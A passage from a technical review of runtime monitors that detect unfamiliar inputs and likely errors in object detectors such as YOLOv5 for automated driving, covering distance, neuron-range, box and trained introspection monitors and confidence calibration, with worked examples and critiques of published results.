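How low these figures are matters more than the gain. Two boxes of the same size, each 100 pixels wide, have an IoU of about 0.036 if one sits 93 pixels to the side of the other. The average may be this low partly because it covers classes that rarely appear in the images. Even so, the detector had largely failed on the accepted images, so they count as missed failures. A threshold of 210 would catch more of them but also reject almost all clean images from the other towns.

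Chen and Wang did not road-test the monitor. They acknowledge that CARLA has a limited range of weather and vehicles, and that a strict threshold could reject real images that the detector can handle. Ordinary photographs from COCO had distances of 260 to 280, so with a threshold of 240 the monitor would probably reject most frames from a real camera. A manufacturer would have to retrain the detector on real images, then calculate a new mean and set a new threshold.

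### Counting neurons outside their usual range

*Runtime Monitoring for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Object Detection Neural Networks* (Hashemi, Křetínský and colleagues, 2022) describes a monitor that checks each neuron's activation separately instead of using a single distance. A neuron here is one position in a feature map, and its activation is the number the network computes there. The team, which included researchers from Audi, monitored PolyYolo, a detector derived from YOLOv3.

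For each neuron i, the monitor stores the mean μᵢ and the standard deviation σᵢ of its activations on training images. If the activations follow a bell curve, about 95% of them lie between μᵢ − kσᵢ and μᵢ + kσᵢ, with k close to 2. Even an ordinary image has some neurons outside their ranges, so the monitor computes their share:

A(x) = neurons outside their range / all monitored neurons

It then compares this share with those of a separate set of ordinary images, the calibration set:

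p(x) = calibration images whose share is at least A(x) / all calibration images

Suppose that 9% of the neurons are outside their ranges for a new frame, and that only 3 of 100 calibration images reach 9%. Then p is 0.03, and a monitor with a limit of 5% rejects the frame. This limit is easier to interpret than a threshold such as 240, because the monitor should reject about 5% of frames that resemble the calibration images. At 30 frames a second, that would still be about 5,400 frames an hour.

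An earlier version of this monitor, designed for image classifiers, had separate ranges for each class. For object detection, Hashemi and colleagues stopped separating the ranges by class, because a pedestrian affects only a small part of the feature map, and a different part in each image. Ranges for the class "pedestrian" would therefore mostly describe the street around the pedestrians.

The team computed the ranges from 500 training images of Cityscapes, a public collection of street scenes, and used 100 others for calibration. The tests covered new Cityscapes images, altered versions of them, and images from two other driving datasets, KITTI and Audi's A2D2. The alterations included impulse noise, which is scattered black and white pixels, and the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), an attack that uses the network's own gradients to find small changes with a large effect on the output.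 The table gives the results for the last hidden layer, with 100 images in each row.

| Test images | Accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| New Cityscapes images | 97 | 3 |
| Gaussian noise, variance 0.02 | 93 | 7 |
| Gaussian noise, variance 0.04 | 9 | 91 |
| Gaussian noise, variance 0.06 | 0 | 100 |
| Impulse noise, strength 0.03 or 0.06 | 0 | 100 |
| FGSM attack, strength 0.02 | 35 | 65 |
| FGSM attack, strength 0.04 | 8 | 92 |
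| FGSM attack, strength 0.06 | 0 | 100 |
| KITTI | 0 | 100 |
| A2D2 | 0 | 100 |

The layer just before it gave similar results, with 6 false alarms on the new Cityscapes images and slightly more accepted images under attack.

The second row is the most worrying. According to Hashemi and colleagues, Gaussian noise with a variance of 0.02 is barely visible to people but greatly reduces the number of objects that PolyYolo detects. The monitor accepted 93 of the 100 images with this noise. The team considers this less critical because PolyYolo still found large objects, but in traffic the small ones may include a child or a distant pedestrian.

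The study counts the results in the last two rows as correct, but it doesn't report how well PolyYolo detects objects in KITTI, which also shows German streets from a moving car. If PolyYolo works reasonably well there, many of the 100 rejections are false alarms. The monitor may have reacted to the camera, the colours or the shape of the image. Such a strong reaction would help reveal that a workshop had installed the wrong camera, but it would be a nuisance if it occurred whenever the vehicle entered another town.

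There is reason to expect similar behaviour from YOLOv5, because *YolOOD* (2024), a study of unfamiliar images that uses YOLOv5, notes that the design has changed little since YOLOv3. However, PolyYolo merges its scales into a single feature map before the output, while YOLOv5 keeps three. A developer would have to fit the ranges separately for each map and decide whether one unusual map is enough to reject the frame. Hashemi and colleagues call for tests on other networks before anyone generalises their results.

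### Boxes around correct detections

Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling (2019), in *Outside the Box*, introduced a monitor that can handle several separate clouds of training data. They designed it for classifiers, on the assumption that inputs of the same class produce similar activations in the last layers of a network. With a detector, the developer can build it from individual detections in four steps:

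1. Run the detector on the training images and collect the feature vector behind each correct detection.
2. For each class, group similar vectors into clusters.
3. For each cluster, store the smallest and the largest value of every feature. These limits form a box in the space of features, which has nothing to do with the box that YOLOv5 draws around an object.
4. On the road, accept a detection if its vector lies inside at least one box of the reported class, and reject it otherwise.

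Henzinger and colleagues leave out vectors from wrong predictions because the monitor seemed to miss fewer errors that way in their experiments. For step 2 they use k-means, a standard method that needs the number of clusters in advance, and keep adding clusters until another one hardly improves the grouping.

Take two features and six correct detections of pedestrians. Three come from daytime images, with feature vectors (0.2, 0.7), (0.3, 0.8) and (0.4, 0.9). The others come from images at night, with (0.7, 0.2), (0.8, 0.1) and (0.9, 0.3). Two clusters give these boxes:

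| Box | First feature | Second feature |
|---|---|---|
| Day | 0.2 to 0.4 | 0.7 to 0.9 |
| Night | 0.7 to 0.9 | 0.1 to 0.3 |

Now YOLOv5 reports a pedestrian with the vector (0.5, 0.5). The vector lies in neither box, so the monitor rejects the detection. A monitor with a single box around all six vectors would have accepted it. A monitor based on Euclidean distance would even have rated it highly typical, because the vector is close to the mean of the six, (0.55, 0.5).

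A second detection has the vector (0.41, 0.85) and misses the day box by 0.01. Because there are only three examples, the miss is more likely due to too little data than to an error. If the developer widens each box by 10% of its width on every side, the upper limit for the first feature rises to 0.42, and the monitor accepts the detection.

A third has the vector (0.4, 0.7), which lies on a corner of the day box. The monitor accepts it, although it breaks the pattern of the three daytime examples, in which both features rise together. Henzinger and colleagues stress that a vector inside the boxes need not resemble any training vector, although one outside them certainly differs from them all.

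Widening becomes more important as the number of features grows. If a cluster contains n training vectors, the chance that a new vector from the same source falls outside the range of a given feature is 2/(n + 1), because each of the n + 1 values is equally likely to be the smallest or the largest. With 1,000 vectors, this is 0.2%. But with 256 independent features, the chance that at least one is outside its range is 1 − (1 − 2/1,001)²⁵⁶, or about 40%. With 10,000 vectors, it falls to about 5%. Real features are correlated, which lowers these figures, but dividing 10,000 vectors into ten clusters still gives tighter boxes and more false alarms.

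The check takes little computation because it requires at most two comparisons per feature for each box. With YOLOv5, the monitor can use the vector from the grid cell that produced the detection. In YOLOv5s, this vector has 128 numbers on the finest grid, 256 on the middle one and 512 on the coarsest, so each grid needs its own boxes. As a pedestrian walks towards the car, the monitor switches from one grid's boxes to another's.

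Hashemi, Křetínský and colleagues (2024) have since combined this approach with their own. Their Gaussian monitor checks each neuron separately, while the clusters used to build the boxes preserve some information about which values occur together.

### Unfamiliar objects and faulty tests

*BAM* applied box monitors to Faster R-CNN, an older and slower type of detector that first proposes regions of the image and then classifies each one. The monitor requires no new network architecture or special training procedure, and on driving data it added only about 0.3 milliseconds of computing time. These results may not carry over to YOLOv5. Faster R-CNN produces a feature vector for each region, cropped to fit the object, whereas a cell in YOLOv5 covers a fixed patch of the image, so its vector may contain more of the background.

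Members of the same group later studied YOLO detectors. *Mitigating Hallucinations in YOLO-based Object Detection Models* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2025) addresses confident false detections of unfamiliar objects, such as a statue reported as a pedestrian. The researchers cite an earlier study that applied six methods from image classification to YOLO, including Mahalanobis distance and the distance to the nearest training examples, but they consider its results far from satisfactory.

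Part of the problem was the test data. The usual measure for these monitors is FPR95. The developer sets the threshold so that the monitor accepts 95% of detections on ordinary images, then counts how many false detections the monitor accepts on images of unfamiliar objects. If it accepts 400 out of 1,000, the FPR95 is 40%.

The count assumes that the second set of images contains no familiar objects. He and colleagues used a detector that recognises more than 500 categories to check 1,852 images from a widely used test set, and found familiar objects in 104 of them. The test counted an error whenever the monitor accepted a correctly detected familiar object, such as a car, in one of these images. Such objects made up almost 14% of all detections by a model trained on BDD-100K, a large driving dataset. This inflated the model's FPR95 by 5.6 percentage points, and that of a model trained on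 everyday photographs by 9.9 points.

The group estimates that 1,652 of the 10,000 ordinary images in the BDD-100K test set show at least one object that belongs to none of the detector's classes. Such objects can make the threshold too loose. Suppose that a developer wants the monitor to accept about 95% of real pedestrians and sets the threshold using 100 reported pedestrians, three of which are statues. If the eight with the most unusual features are the three statues and five real people, the monitor could reject all eight and still meet the target. But if the labels don't identify the statues, the developer assumes that all 100 are real and allows only five rejections, which loosens the threshold. Real objects with a rare appearance have the same effect. He and colleagues cite birds with odd shapes or colours, some of which had more unusual features than most of the unfamiliar objects.

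These findings make published comparisons hard to interpret, because a monitor that looks poor may have been right in some of the cases counted as errors. The monitors are still not good enough, though, so He and colleagues propose changing the detector as well. They collect images of things that resemble the known classes and continue training the detector with these things treated as background, so that it gives them low objectness scores. Combined with a monitor for the remaining detections, this training reduced false detections of unfamiliar objects by 88% on BDD-100K.

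A developer who adopts this method has to measure separately whether the retrained detector misses more real pedestrians, since some of them also look unusual. The developer also has to recompute the monitor's means, ranges or boxes after retraining. *Revisiting Out-of-Distribution Detection in Real-time Object Detection* (2026), a journal article on the same problem, argues that better scores and thresholds alone bring only small gains.

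### A missed pedestrian with ordinary features

He and colleagues point out that this kind of filter can check only objects the detector has reported. The monitor can reject a statue that YOLOv5 reports as a pedestrian by examining the feature vector behind the box, but it can't catch a real pedestrian that YOLOv5 misses, because there is no box or vector to examine. Very unfamiliar objects may be especially likely to be missed. *FindMeIfYouCan* (2025) found that detectors have more difficulty locating objects that are very different from the training classes than objects that resemble those classes.

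Monitors that check the whole frame don't depend on a reported box, but one pedestrian has very little effect on them. A pedestrian who is 20 pixels tall and 7 pixels wide after resizing touches at most eight of the 6,400 cells on the finest grid. If a channel changed by five standard deviations in all eight cells, its average over the grid would change by only about 0.006 standard deviations. Neighbouring cells also respond to the pedestrian, because each draws on a larger patch of the image, but even if 100 cells changed by the same amount, the average would change by less than 0.1 standard deviations.

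A monitor could instead compare the features in every cell with those from the training images. This would help when an object's features are unlike any in the training set. But the backbone may produce nearly the same features for a pedestrian in dark clothes as for the dark hedge behind her. If YOLOv5 then fails to detect her, the monitor would not flag the error, because the training images contain many hedges and the distance to the training data stays small.

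## Networks trained to predict the detector's errors

A developer can train a second, much smaller network to predict from the detector's features whether the detector has just made an error. Researchers often call this introspection. The training uses labelled images, which show where the detector was wrong. They provide more direct information about errors than a frame's distance from the training data, which barely changes when a pedestrian's features look like those of an ordinary hedge.

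### From labelled mistakes to a monitor

Yatbaz, Dianati and colleagues (2023), in *Introspection of 2D Object Detection using Processed Neural Activation Patterns*, describe a procedure that most of these studies follow in some form:

1. Split the labelled driving images into three parts, for example 60% for the detector, 20% for the monitor and 20% for the final test.
2. Train the detector on the first part and then freeze it, so that its weights no longer change.
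3. Run the detector on the second part, compare its boxes with the hand-drawn ones, and mark each frame as 1 (error) or 0 (no error).
4. Train the small network to predict this mark from the detector's internal features.
5. Measure on the third part how often the prediction is right.

For KITTI, which has 7,481 labelled images, this leaves about 1,500 for training the monitor. The detector's own training images are a poor substitute because the detector was fitted to them and makes fewer errors on them than it will on the road.

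Error frames can be rare even in the second part. In the KITTI experiments of Yatbaz and colleagues there was one for every ten frames without an error, so a network that always answered "no error" would be right 91% of the time. Training therefore has to give the rare frames more weight. Keser and Knoll (2026), in *LFA*, do this with a weighted cross-entropy loss, which for a single frame is

L = −[ w · y · log p + (1 − y) · log(1 − p) ]

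Here y is the mark, p is the network's predicted error probability, and w is the number of error-free frames divided by the number of error frames. If one frame in eleven is an error frame, w is 10, and the loss for a missed error is ten times the loss for an equally confident false alarm.

The ratio also limits the test's precision. If 1,500 test images contain about 136 error frames, missing one more of them raises the share of missed failures by 0.7 percentage points.

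### Two ways to mark an error

The third step requires a definition of a bad frame. Early studies calculated the mAP of each frame and marked the frame as an error if the value was below a threshold, often 0.5. More recent ones mark a frame as soon as the detector misses a single object. The two labels can disagree in both directions, as these invented frames with the classes "vehicle" and "people" show:

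| What happened in the frame | Vehicle precision | People precision | mAP | mAP below 0.5? | Missed object? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five cars found, one of four pedestrians missed | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.88 | No | Yes |
| All five cars found, the only pedestrian missed | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.50 | No | Yes |
| No cars; the only pedestrian found, but two false detections have higher scores | – | 0.33 | 0.33 | Yes | No |

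In the second frame, the detector missed every pedestrian, but the mAP is still at least 0.5, so a monitor trained with this label would learn to treat such frames as acceptable. Keser and Knoll chose the missed-object label for this reason, citing a survey by Yatbaz, Dianati and Woodman (2023). Their label uses the common IoU requirement of 0.5, so an object with a badly placed box also counts as missed. The label ignores false detections and gives a missed car at the horizon the same weight as a missed child directly in front of the vehicle.

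The labels also depend differently on how crowded a street is. Suppose a detector misses each object independently with a probability of 5%. A frame with one object contains a miss 5% of the time, and a frame with 20 objects contains at least one 64% of the time. A monitor could therefore predict the missed-object label quite well just by recognising busy streets, without learning anything about which pedestrian the detector misses.

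With the mAP label, the relation seems to be reversed, with fewer detections in the bad frames. Rahman, Sünderhauf and Dayoub (2020), in *Per-frame mAP Prediction for Continuous Performance Monitoring of Object Detection During Deployment*, expected crowded scenes to be harder and tried the number of confident detections as a warning sign. When training and test images came from the same dataset, its AUROC was between 0.11 and 0.37, well below the 0.5 expected by chance, so bad frames tended to have fewer detections. On KITTI, with the larger of two backbones, treating a low count as the warning sign would turn 0.11 into 0.89, better than the 0.846 their trained network reached. On the more varied BDD images, the reversed count would reach only about 0.64, compared with about 0.80 for the network, so there the network had clearly learned more than the number of detections.

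### Predicting mAP for a frame and for a window

Rahman and colleagues calculated the mean, maximum and standard deviation of each channel in the last layer of Faster R-CNN's backbone. They then trained a small neural classifier on these numbers to recognise the frames with the lowest mAP. The maximum and standard deviation preserve some information that the mean loses, since one strongly responding cell can set a channel's maximum.

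The AUROC was between 0.795 and 0.902 when the test images came from the same dataset as the training images. It was 0.825 and 0.856 for detectors and monitors trained on KITTI and tested on BDD, but only 0.587 and 0.696 for those trained on BDD and tested on KITTI.

For changed datasets, Rahman and colleagues also emphasise the share of bad frames for which the monitor gave a warning, which was 81.4% for the monitor with the AUROC of 0.587. With an AUROC that low, the monitor must also have warned about at least 28% of the good frames, and probably far more. The 81.4% figure is therefore weak evidence that the monitor adapted to the new dataset.

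*Online Monitoring of Object Detection Performance During Deployment* (Rahman, Sünderhauf and Dayoub, 2020), a second study by the same team, replaced single frames with sliding windows of ten frames. The mAP is steadier over ten frames than over one. An irrelevant change in viewpoint can make it jump between neighbouring frames, and a monitor that follows these jumps raises unnecessary alarms.

The monitor takes feature maps from all convolutional layers of the backbone and averages each over its channels, which keeps the position of a response but not its type. It stacks the ten maps from each layer, filters the stack and joins the result to the next layer's stack, repeating this through the last layer. It uses this cascade to predict one of five mAP ranges, each 0.2 wide. The critical mAP threshold was 0.4.

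The team tested the monitor with Faster R-CNN and RetinaNet, which finds objects in a single pass as YOLOv5 does. The detector was trained on one of three datasets (KITTI, BDD and Waymo's driving recordings), the monitor was trained on another, and the test used the third. Despite the differences between datasets, the AUROC was between 0.860 and 0.929, and the monitor caught 88% to 95% of the bad windows while rejecting 5% of the good ones. A simpler monitor that used pooled features from the last layer had an AUROC of only 0.56 to 0.75.

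These are the best results in this line of work, but some of them are inconsistent with each other. In one test, Rahman and colleagues report that the monitor caught 95% of the bad windows and wrongly flagged 6.4% of the good ones. Those rates imply an AUROC of at least 0.889, but they report 0.873.

The monitor's predictions are also less useful for braking than the reported results imply. The team removed all objects less than 25 pixels wide or high, so a pedestrian 60 pixels tall and 20 wide would not have counted. A larger pedestrian whom the detector misses in two frames out of ten hardly lowers the mAP of the window. The prediction is therefore a better indicator of the detector's overall performance on a street scene than of whether it has detected every pedestrian.

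The monitor took 3.3 milliseconds per prediction, and the detector took 28. YOLOv5s takes only 6.4 milliseconds on a similar graphics processor, so adding the same monitor would increase the total time by about half.

Yatbaz and colleagues went back to single frames and the last backbone layer, but simplified the features first. Their method, activation shaping, sets all activations below a chosen percentile to zero. For example, if ten activations add up to 10, and two of them are 3 and 5 while the other eight are small, zeroing the lowest 80% leaves only the 3 and the 5. One variant keeps these two values unchanged. Another replaces each with the original sum divided by the number of remaining activations, here 10/2 = 5. A third multiplies each by e^(10/8), or about 3.5, where 10 is the sum before zeroing and 8 is the sum after.

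On BDD, shaping reduced the share of missed failures by 14% for the one-stage detector FCOS. *Run-time Introspection of 2D Object Detection in Automated Driving Systems* (Yatbaz, Dianati and colleagues, 2024), a longer study, added Faster R-CNN and YOLOv8 and reported a missed-failure rate on BDD 9 to 17 percentage points lower than with earlier methods. Both studies used the mAP label with a threshold of 0.5.

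### Attention over several layers

Keser and Knoll's monitor, Layer Feature Attention, uses features from four stages of the backbone and learns how much weight to give each. They doubted that the last layer is the best input for a monitor, because early layers preserve the fine detail of small or half-hidden pedestrians, while later layers represent the scene more broadly.

It first averages every channel over the whole map, which gives four vectors with 256, 512, 1,024 and 2,048 numbers. A separate matrix for each stage converts its vector to a common length. The monitor then adds a fifth vector, the classification token, which starts out the same for every image and collects information from the other four. How much it takes from each depends on the attention weights:

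α = softmax( q · Kᵀ / √d )

The vector q comes from the token, the rows of K come from the five vectors, and d is their length. Softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1. For example, ignoring the token's own share, scores of 0, 1, 2 and 1 for the four stages would give weights of 0.07, 0.20, 0.53 and 0.20. Two further layers turn the updated token into a prediction of "error" or "no error". The whole monitor has 1.8 million parameters and runs in less than a millisecond.

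The experiments used Faster R-CNN and DETR, an attention-based detector. The table compares the monitor with a simpler one that uses only the last backbone layer and no shaping.

| Dataset | Detector | AUROC, last layer | AUROC, four layers | Missed failures, last layer | Missed failures, four layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI | DETR | 0.891 | 0.912 | 6% | 21% |
| KITTI | Faster R-CNN | 0.793 | 0.842 | 20% | 20% |
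| BDD100K | DETR | 0.774 | 0.805 | 33% | 13% |
| BDD100K | Faster R-CNN | 0.697 | 0.716 | 4% | 3% |

In all four cases, the four-layer monitor had a higher AUROC than every other monitor, including those that use activation shaping or the detector's confidence scores. Shaping slightly lowered the AUROC in three of the four cases, which puts the earlier gains in doubt, at least for the missed-object label.

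Most of the improvement for Faster R-CNN on KITTI came from using several layers. With equal weights instead of learned attention, the AUROC was still 0.820. Attention did reduce missed failures from 28% to 20%. The second stage had the largest weight on KITTI (0.50), and the third had the largest on BDD100K (0.67). The first stage contributed little on either dataset, which is surprising if fine detail reveals missed pedestrians.

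In the first row, the monitor with the best AUROC in the study missed more than three times as many errors as the simpler one. This is possible because the share of missed failures depends on the threshold, while AUROC does not. A monitor that gives every error frame a score of 0.45 and every other frame 0.30 has a perfect AUROC of 1, but it misses every error at a threshold of 0.5. Layer Feature Attention apparently ranked the frames better but raised fewer alarms.

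Keser and Knoll attribute the result to DETR's accuracy on KITTI, which left few error frames. Their own numbers make this doubtful, because they imply that error frames outnumbered error-free ones. The simpler monitor catches 94% of error frames and has an F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) of 0.95, so about 96% of its alarms are correct. That makes 3.6 false alarms for every 100 error frames. With an AUROC of only 0.89, a monitor that catches 94% of error frames must also raise false alarms on at least 5.3% of error-free frames. There were therefore at most 68 error-free frames for every 100 error frames.

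Unless F1 was an average over both kinds of frame, then, DETR missed something in most of the test images. In that case, a monitor could reject nearly every frame and still have few missed failures and a high F1. Only the share of error-free frames that each monitor rejected could show whether this happened, and Keser and Knoll do not report it.

They show two false alarms and attribute both to missing labels. DETR had found unlabelled distant vehicles in one image, and Faster R-CNN had found an unlabelled bicycle in the other. But both alarms would still have been false with complete labels, because the detectors had found these objects.

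### The price in false alarms

*TRIM* (Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati, 2026) monitors CenterPoint, which detects objects in LiDAR (laser scanner) point clouds, on the nuScenes driving dataset. Its error labels cover only road users up to 50 metres ahead and 5.5 metres to either side, which excludes many misses that do not matter to the car. The monitor summarises each channel with five statistics and uses four successive frames, spanning 1.5 seconds. Its AUROC was 0.704, compared with 0.686 when using a single frame.

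| Error frames caught | Error-free frames rejected |
|---|---|
| 50% | 24% |
| 80% | 50% |
| 90% | 64% |
| 95% | 76% |

Of the 6,019 test frames, 918 were error frames. When the monitor catches 95% of these, it raises about 870 correct alarms and 3,870 false ones, so about four out of five alarms are false. Yatbaz and colleagues therefore describe the monitor as a signal to combine with other evidence, not as a standalone safety mechanism.

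Camera features may be more informative than LiDAR features, so these rates do not apply directly to YOLOv5. Still, Layer Feature Attention had a similar AUROC of 0.716 with Faster R-CNN on BDD100K, where it missed 3% of the error frames. To do so, it must have rejected at least 26% of the error-free frames, and if its scores resemble the LiDAR monitor's, the actual share was much higher.

In the LiDAR study, a network trained on the error marks had an AUROC of 0.679, slightly better than the 0.617 obtained from the same features by measuring the distance to the 50 nearest error-free training frames.

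### Comparing YOLOv8 with a second image network

In *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026) obtained a much larger gain with a detector closer to YOLOv5, the large YOLOv8 model. They considered only the detection of people and counted an image as unsafe if the detector missed at least one person.

Their monitor uses a second source of features, DINO, a general image network that learned from pictures without labels. DINO reduces the whole image to 768 numbers. The monitor scales YOLOv8's three feature maps to the same size, adds them and processes the result with attention layers that can also draw on the DINO numbers. Two small networks then turn the YOLOv8 features and the DINO features into vectors a and b, each with 64 numbers, and the monitor compares their directions:

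s = (a · b) / (|a| · |b|)

This cosine similarity, s, is 1 if the vectors point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. Training pushes s up for safe images and down for unsafe ones. The monitor accepts an image if s is above 0.843, an angle below about 32.5°. Two random vectors with 64 numbers are almost perpendicular, so Zimmermann and colleagues hope the monitor will reject inputs that neither network can handle.

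YOLOv8 detected 64.3% of the people in 2,693 COCO photographs, and 84.5% of the people in the images that the monitor accepted. The monitor's AUROC for separating safe from unsafe images was 0.929. Three monitors that measured how unusual the YOLOv8 features were had AUROCs between 0.525 and 0.543, barely above chance. On ordinary images, unusual features are evidently only weakly related to missed people.

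As with the ODD rules for the landing drone, the gain in recall comes only from leaving images out. The 84.5% comes from a setting labelled "5% FPR", a false positive rate of the monitor. Zimmermann and colleagues call it a false-alarm rate and say it is 0% when the monitor accepts every image, so it must be the share of safe images that the monitor rejects. The paper doesn't give the total rejected, which also includes unsafe images.

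The two recall figures imply that at least 24% of the people were in images that the monitor rejected. YOLOv8 found 64.3 of every 100 people overall and 84.5% of the people in accepted images. Even if everyone it found was in an accepted image, those images would contain only 76 of every 100 people (64.3 / 0.845). A car that applied such a monitor to every frame might have to do without its camera detector in many of the scenes that contain people.

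Contrary to usual practice, the monitor was trained on errors that YOLOv8 made on COCO's training images, which YOLOv8 had already seen in its own training. The threshold comes from the same collection. The good result on separate test photographs suggests that this did little harm, but the share of safe images rejected there may differ from 5%.

Zimmermann and colleagues applied the same threshold to cartoons, sketches, paintings, handmade figures, tattoos, and photographs taken in rain, snow or fog. Average recall on accepted images was only 34.2%, compared with 29.1% without a monitor. In their conclusion, they claim about 85% for new visual domains as well, which contradicts these results.

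The weather photographs are more relevant to driving than the sketches. On them, the monitor raised recall from 66.1% to 71.4%, a useful gain but a much smaller one than on ordinary photographs. Across all six styles, the AUROC was 0.803. The monitor still partly separated better images from worse ones, but a threshold set on ordinary photographs let through too many bad ones.

Running DINO in a vehicle takes a lot of computation. The version in the main experiments has 86 million parameters, about twelve times as many as YOLOv5s and roughly as many as YOLOv5x. Zimmermann and colleagues acknowledge that it adds significant overhead but did not measure the delay. They suggest checking only every few frames. If the monitor checked every tenth frame of a 30-frame-per-second video, a car at 50 km/h would travel 4.6 metres between checks.

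It is still unclear whether DINO is worth the extra computing time. A network trained on DINO features alone raised recall only to 69.1%, so the YOLOv8 features are essential. But the experiments that removed individual parts didn't include a network trained on the YOLOv8 features alone, which might come close to 84.5% recall with almost no extra computing time.

### Fitting the monitor to YOLOv5

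None of these studies used YOLOv5. The most similar detector they used is YOLOv8, whose three feature maps have the same grid sizes, so Zimmermann and colleagues' design needs new input layers but can otherwise keep its structure. Layer Feature Attention would take three vectors instead of four, with lengths of 128, 256 and 512 for YOLOv5s. Larger variants of YOLOv5 have more channels, so a monitor built for one size does not fit another.

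The developer has to choose between feature maps from the backbone and those from the neck. In the LiDAR study, the neck was the weakest source, with an AUROC of 0.637 compared with 0.694 for the middle of the backbone, and adding it to the best combination made the result worse. But Zimmermann and colleagues used maps from the neck with good results, so the developer has to test both on YOLOv5 to find out which works better.

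Averaging over a map also includes the grey padding, which fills 44% of the cells when a 1920×1080 frame is fitted into a square input. The averages should exclude these cells, especially if the vehicle's cameras produce images of different shapes.

It matters more that the error labels match the detector as the vehicle uses it than which architecture the network has. Zimmermann and colleagues counted a person as found only if the score was at least 0.5, while YOLOv5 by default reports boxes with scores of 0.25 or higher. A pedestrian detected with a score of 0.40 would therefore be labelled an error but count as a correct detection in the car. If an engineer later changes the confidence threshold or the NMS limit, the old labels are wrong, even though the detector's weights have not changed. Retraining YOLOv5 makes both the labels and the features obsolete.

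Neighbouring video frames are nearly identical, so a random split puts almost the same picture into both the training and the test set, which makes the monitor look better than it is. Yatbaz and colleagues avoided this by keeping every scene entirely in one set. They trained their monitor on 22,507 labelled frames, and the detector had made errors in 3,040 of them. A better detector makes fewer errors, so a developer has to label more frames to collect the same number.

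### Errors without examples

A trained monitor learns which features accompanied the detector's errors in one collection of images. If YOLOv5 failed mostly at night and in dense crowds in those images, the monitor learns to reject dark or crowded frames. This training gives it no basis for judging a frame that shows an overturned truck on a sunny, empty road. It may well accept the frame, because bright, empty scenes in the training images were nearly always error-free.

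When Rahman and colleagues moved a monitor from BDD to KITTI, its AUROC fell from about 0.80 to 0.59, which suggests that performance can drop sharply even between two collections of ordinary street scenes. Adding training images from more places should help, as their second study indicates, but only with the kinds of error that occur in those images.

Distance monitors, by contrast, are weak on ordinary photographs. One that compared YOLOv8's features with those of the nearest training images was nearly useless on such photographs. In the experiments with changed styles, however, it reached an average recall of 32.8%, close to the trained monitor's 34.2%, and it did better than the trained monitor on sketches. A vehicle could run both monitors, since they use the same features, but their false alarms would add up.

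Neither kind can catch a missed pedestrian if YOLOv5 computes the same features for her as for the hedge behind her, no matter how many errors the developer collects. DINO might represent her differently from the hedge, but its 768 numbers describe the entire street, so they may contain little information about her.

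## Confidence scores and uncertainty estimates

YOLOv5 outputs a confidence score with every box, so using the score does not require processing the training images first, as distance monitors do, or thousands of labelled frames, as trained monitors do. However, nothing in the detector guarantees that a box with a score of 0.9 has a 90% chance of being right.

### One score from two factors

YOLOv5 computes its confidence score by multiplying objectness by class probability, so the score doesn't show which of the two is low. An objectness of 0.9 and a pedestrian probability of 0.5 give a score of 0.45. Something is probably there, but its class is unclear. An objectness of 0.5 and a pedestrian probability of 0.9 give the same score, but it is doubtful whether an object is there. The first case is more serious for a car about to drive through that spot. A monitor needs the raw output to distinguish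 the two cases, since the reported list of detections contains only the product.

YOLOv5's confidence score is the product of objectness and class probability, neither of which is a measured frequency of success. In Ultralytics' training code, the objectness target for a candidate on a real object is its IoU with the hand-drawn box, so training pushes the objectness of a candidate with an IoU of 0.7 towards 0.7, although the common rule counts such a box as fully correct. Other influences raise scores, such as a poster that looks just like a pedestrian. Zouzou, Andéol and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP*, warn that the product often overestimates or underestimates the true uncertainty.

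### How often a score of 0.9 is right

A detector is calibrated if its scores match its success rate, so that 90 of 100 boxes with a score of 0.9 are right. To check this, a developer runs the detector on labelled images, sorts the reported boxes into bins by score and compares each bin's mean score with its precision. Suppose that 400 boxes fall into three bins:

| Mean score | Boxes | Right | Precision | Gap |
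|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 100 | 75 | 0.75 | 0.15 |
| 0.60 | 200 | 130 | 0.65 | 0.05 |
| 0.30 | 100 | 30 | 0.30 | 0.00 |

Only 75 of the 100 boxes at 0.9 are right, so the detector is overconfident there. At 0.6 it is slightly underconfident. The detection expected calibration error (D-ECE), which *Multivariate Confidence Calibration for Object Detection* (2020) introduced, combines the gaps into one number. *Cal-DETR* (2023) writes it as

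D-ECE = Σ (n_b / N) · | precision(b) − confidence(b) |

where n_b is the number of boxes in bin b and N is the number in all bins. Here the result is 0.25 × 0.15 + 0.5 × 0.05 + 0.25 × 0, or about 0.06.

A bin's precision can also hide opposite errors. Suppose a bin contains 100 boxes with a score of 0.9, 50 around large, near objects and 50 around small, distant ones. If 48 of the near boxes and 27 of the distant ones are right, the bin's precision is 0.75, which is too low for the near objects (0.96) and much too high for the distant ones (0.54). The 2020 study therefore lets the correction depend on a box's position and size as well as its score.

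Measured calibration also depends on how closely a detection must overlap the ground truth to count as correct. Conde, Lopes and Premebida (2023), in *A Theoretical and Practical Framework for Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Object Detection*, measured the calibration of all five sizes of YOLOv5 on COCO. The largest had a lower D-ECE than the smallest when the minimum IoU was 0.5, but a higher one when the minimum was 0.65.

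### Correcting the scores on held-out images

Histogram binning corrects the scores with a lookup table. The developer measures each bin's precision on labelled images that the detector wasn't trained on, and the software replaces each new score with its bin's precision. In the example, 0.9 becomes 0.75 and 0.6 becomes 0.65.

Temperature scaling uses a single number T instead of a table:

new score = σ( ln( s / (1 − s) ) / T )

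Temperature scaling with T = 2 changes a score of 0.9 to 0.75. But it changes 0.6 to 0.55, further from the measured 0.65, because a single temperature can't correct overconfidence in one bin and underconfidence in another. *Gradient-Based Quantification of Epistemic Uncertainty for Deep Object Detectors* (2021) still cites evidence that temperature scaling improves the calibration of detectors.

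The developer has to adjust the confidence threshold too. With T = 2, a score of 0.10 becomes 0.25, so a threshold left at 0.25 would let through many weak candidates.

Temperature scaling gives the planning software confidence scores that better match how often boxes are correct, but it never changes the order of the scores. If a poster mistaken for a pedestrian scores 0.61 and a real pedestrian on the crossing scores 0.40, the poster still ranks higher after scaling. The corrected scores therefore separate correct boxes from wrong ones no better than the original scores did.

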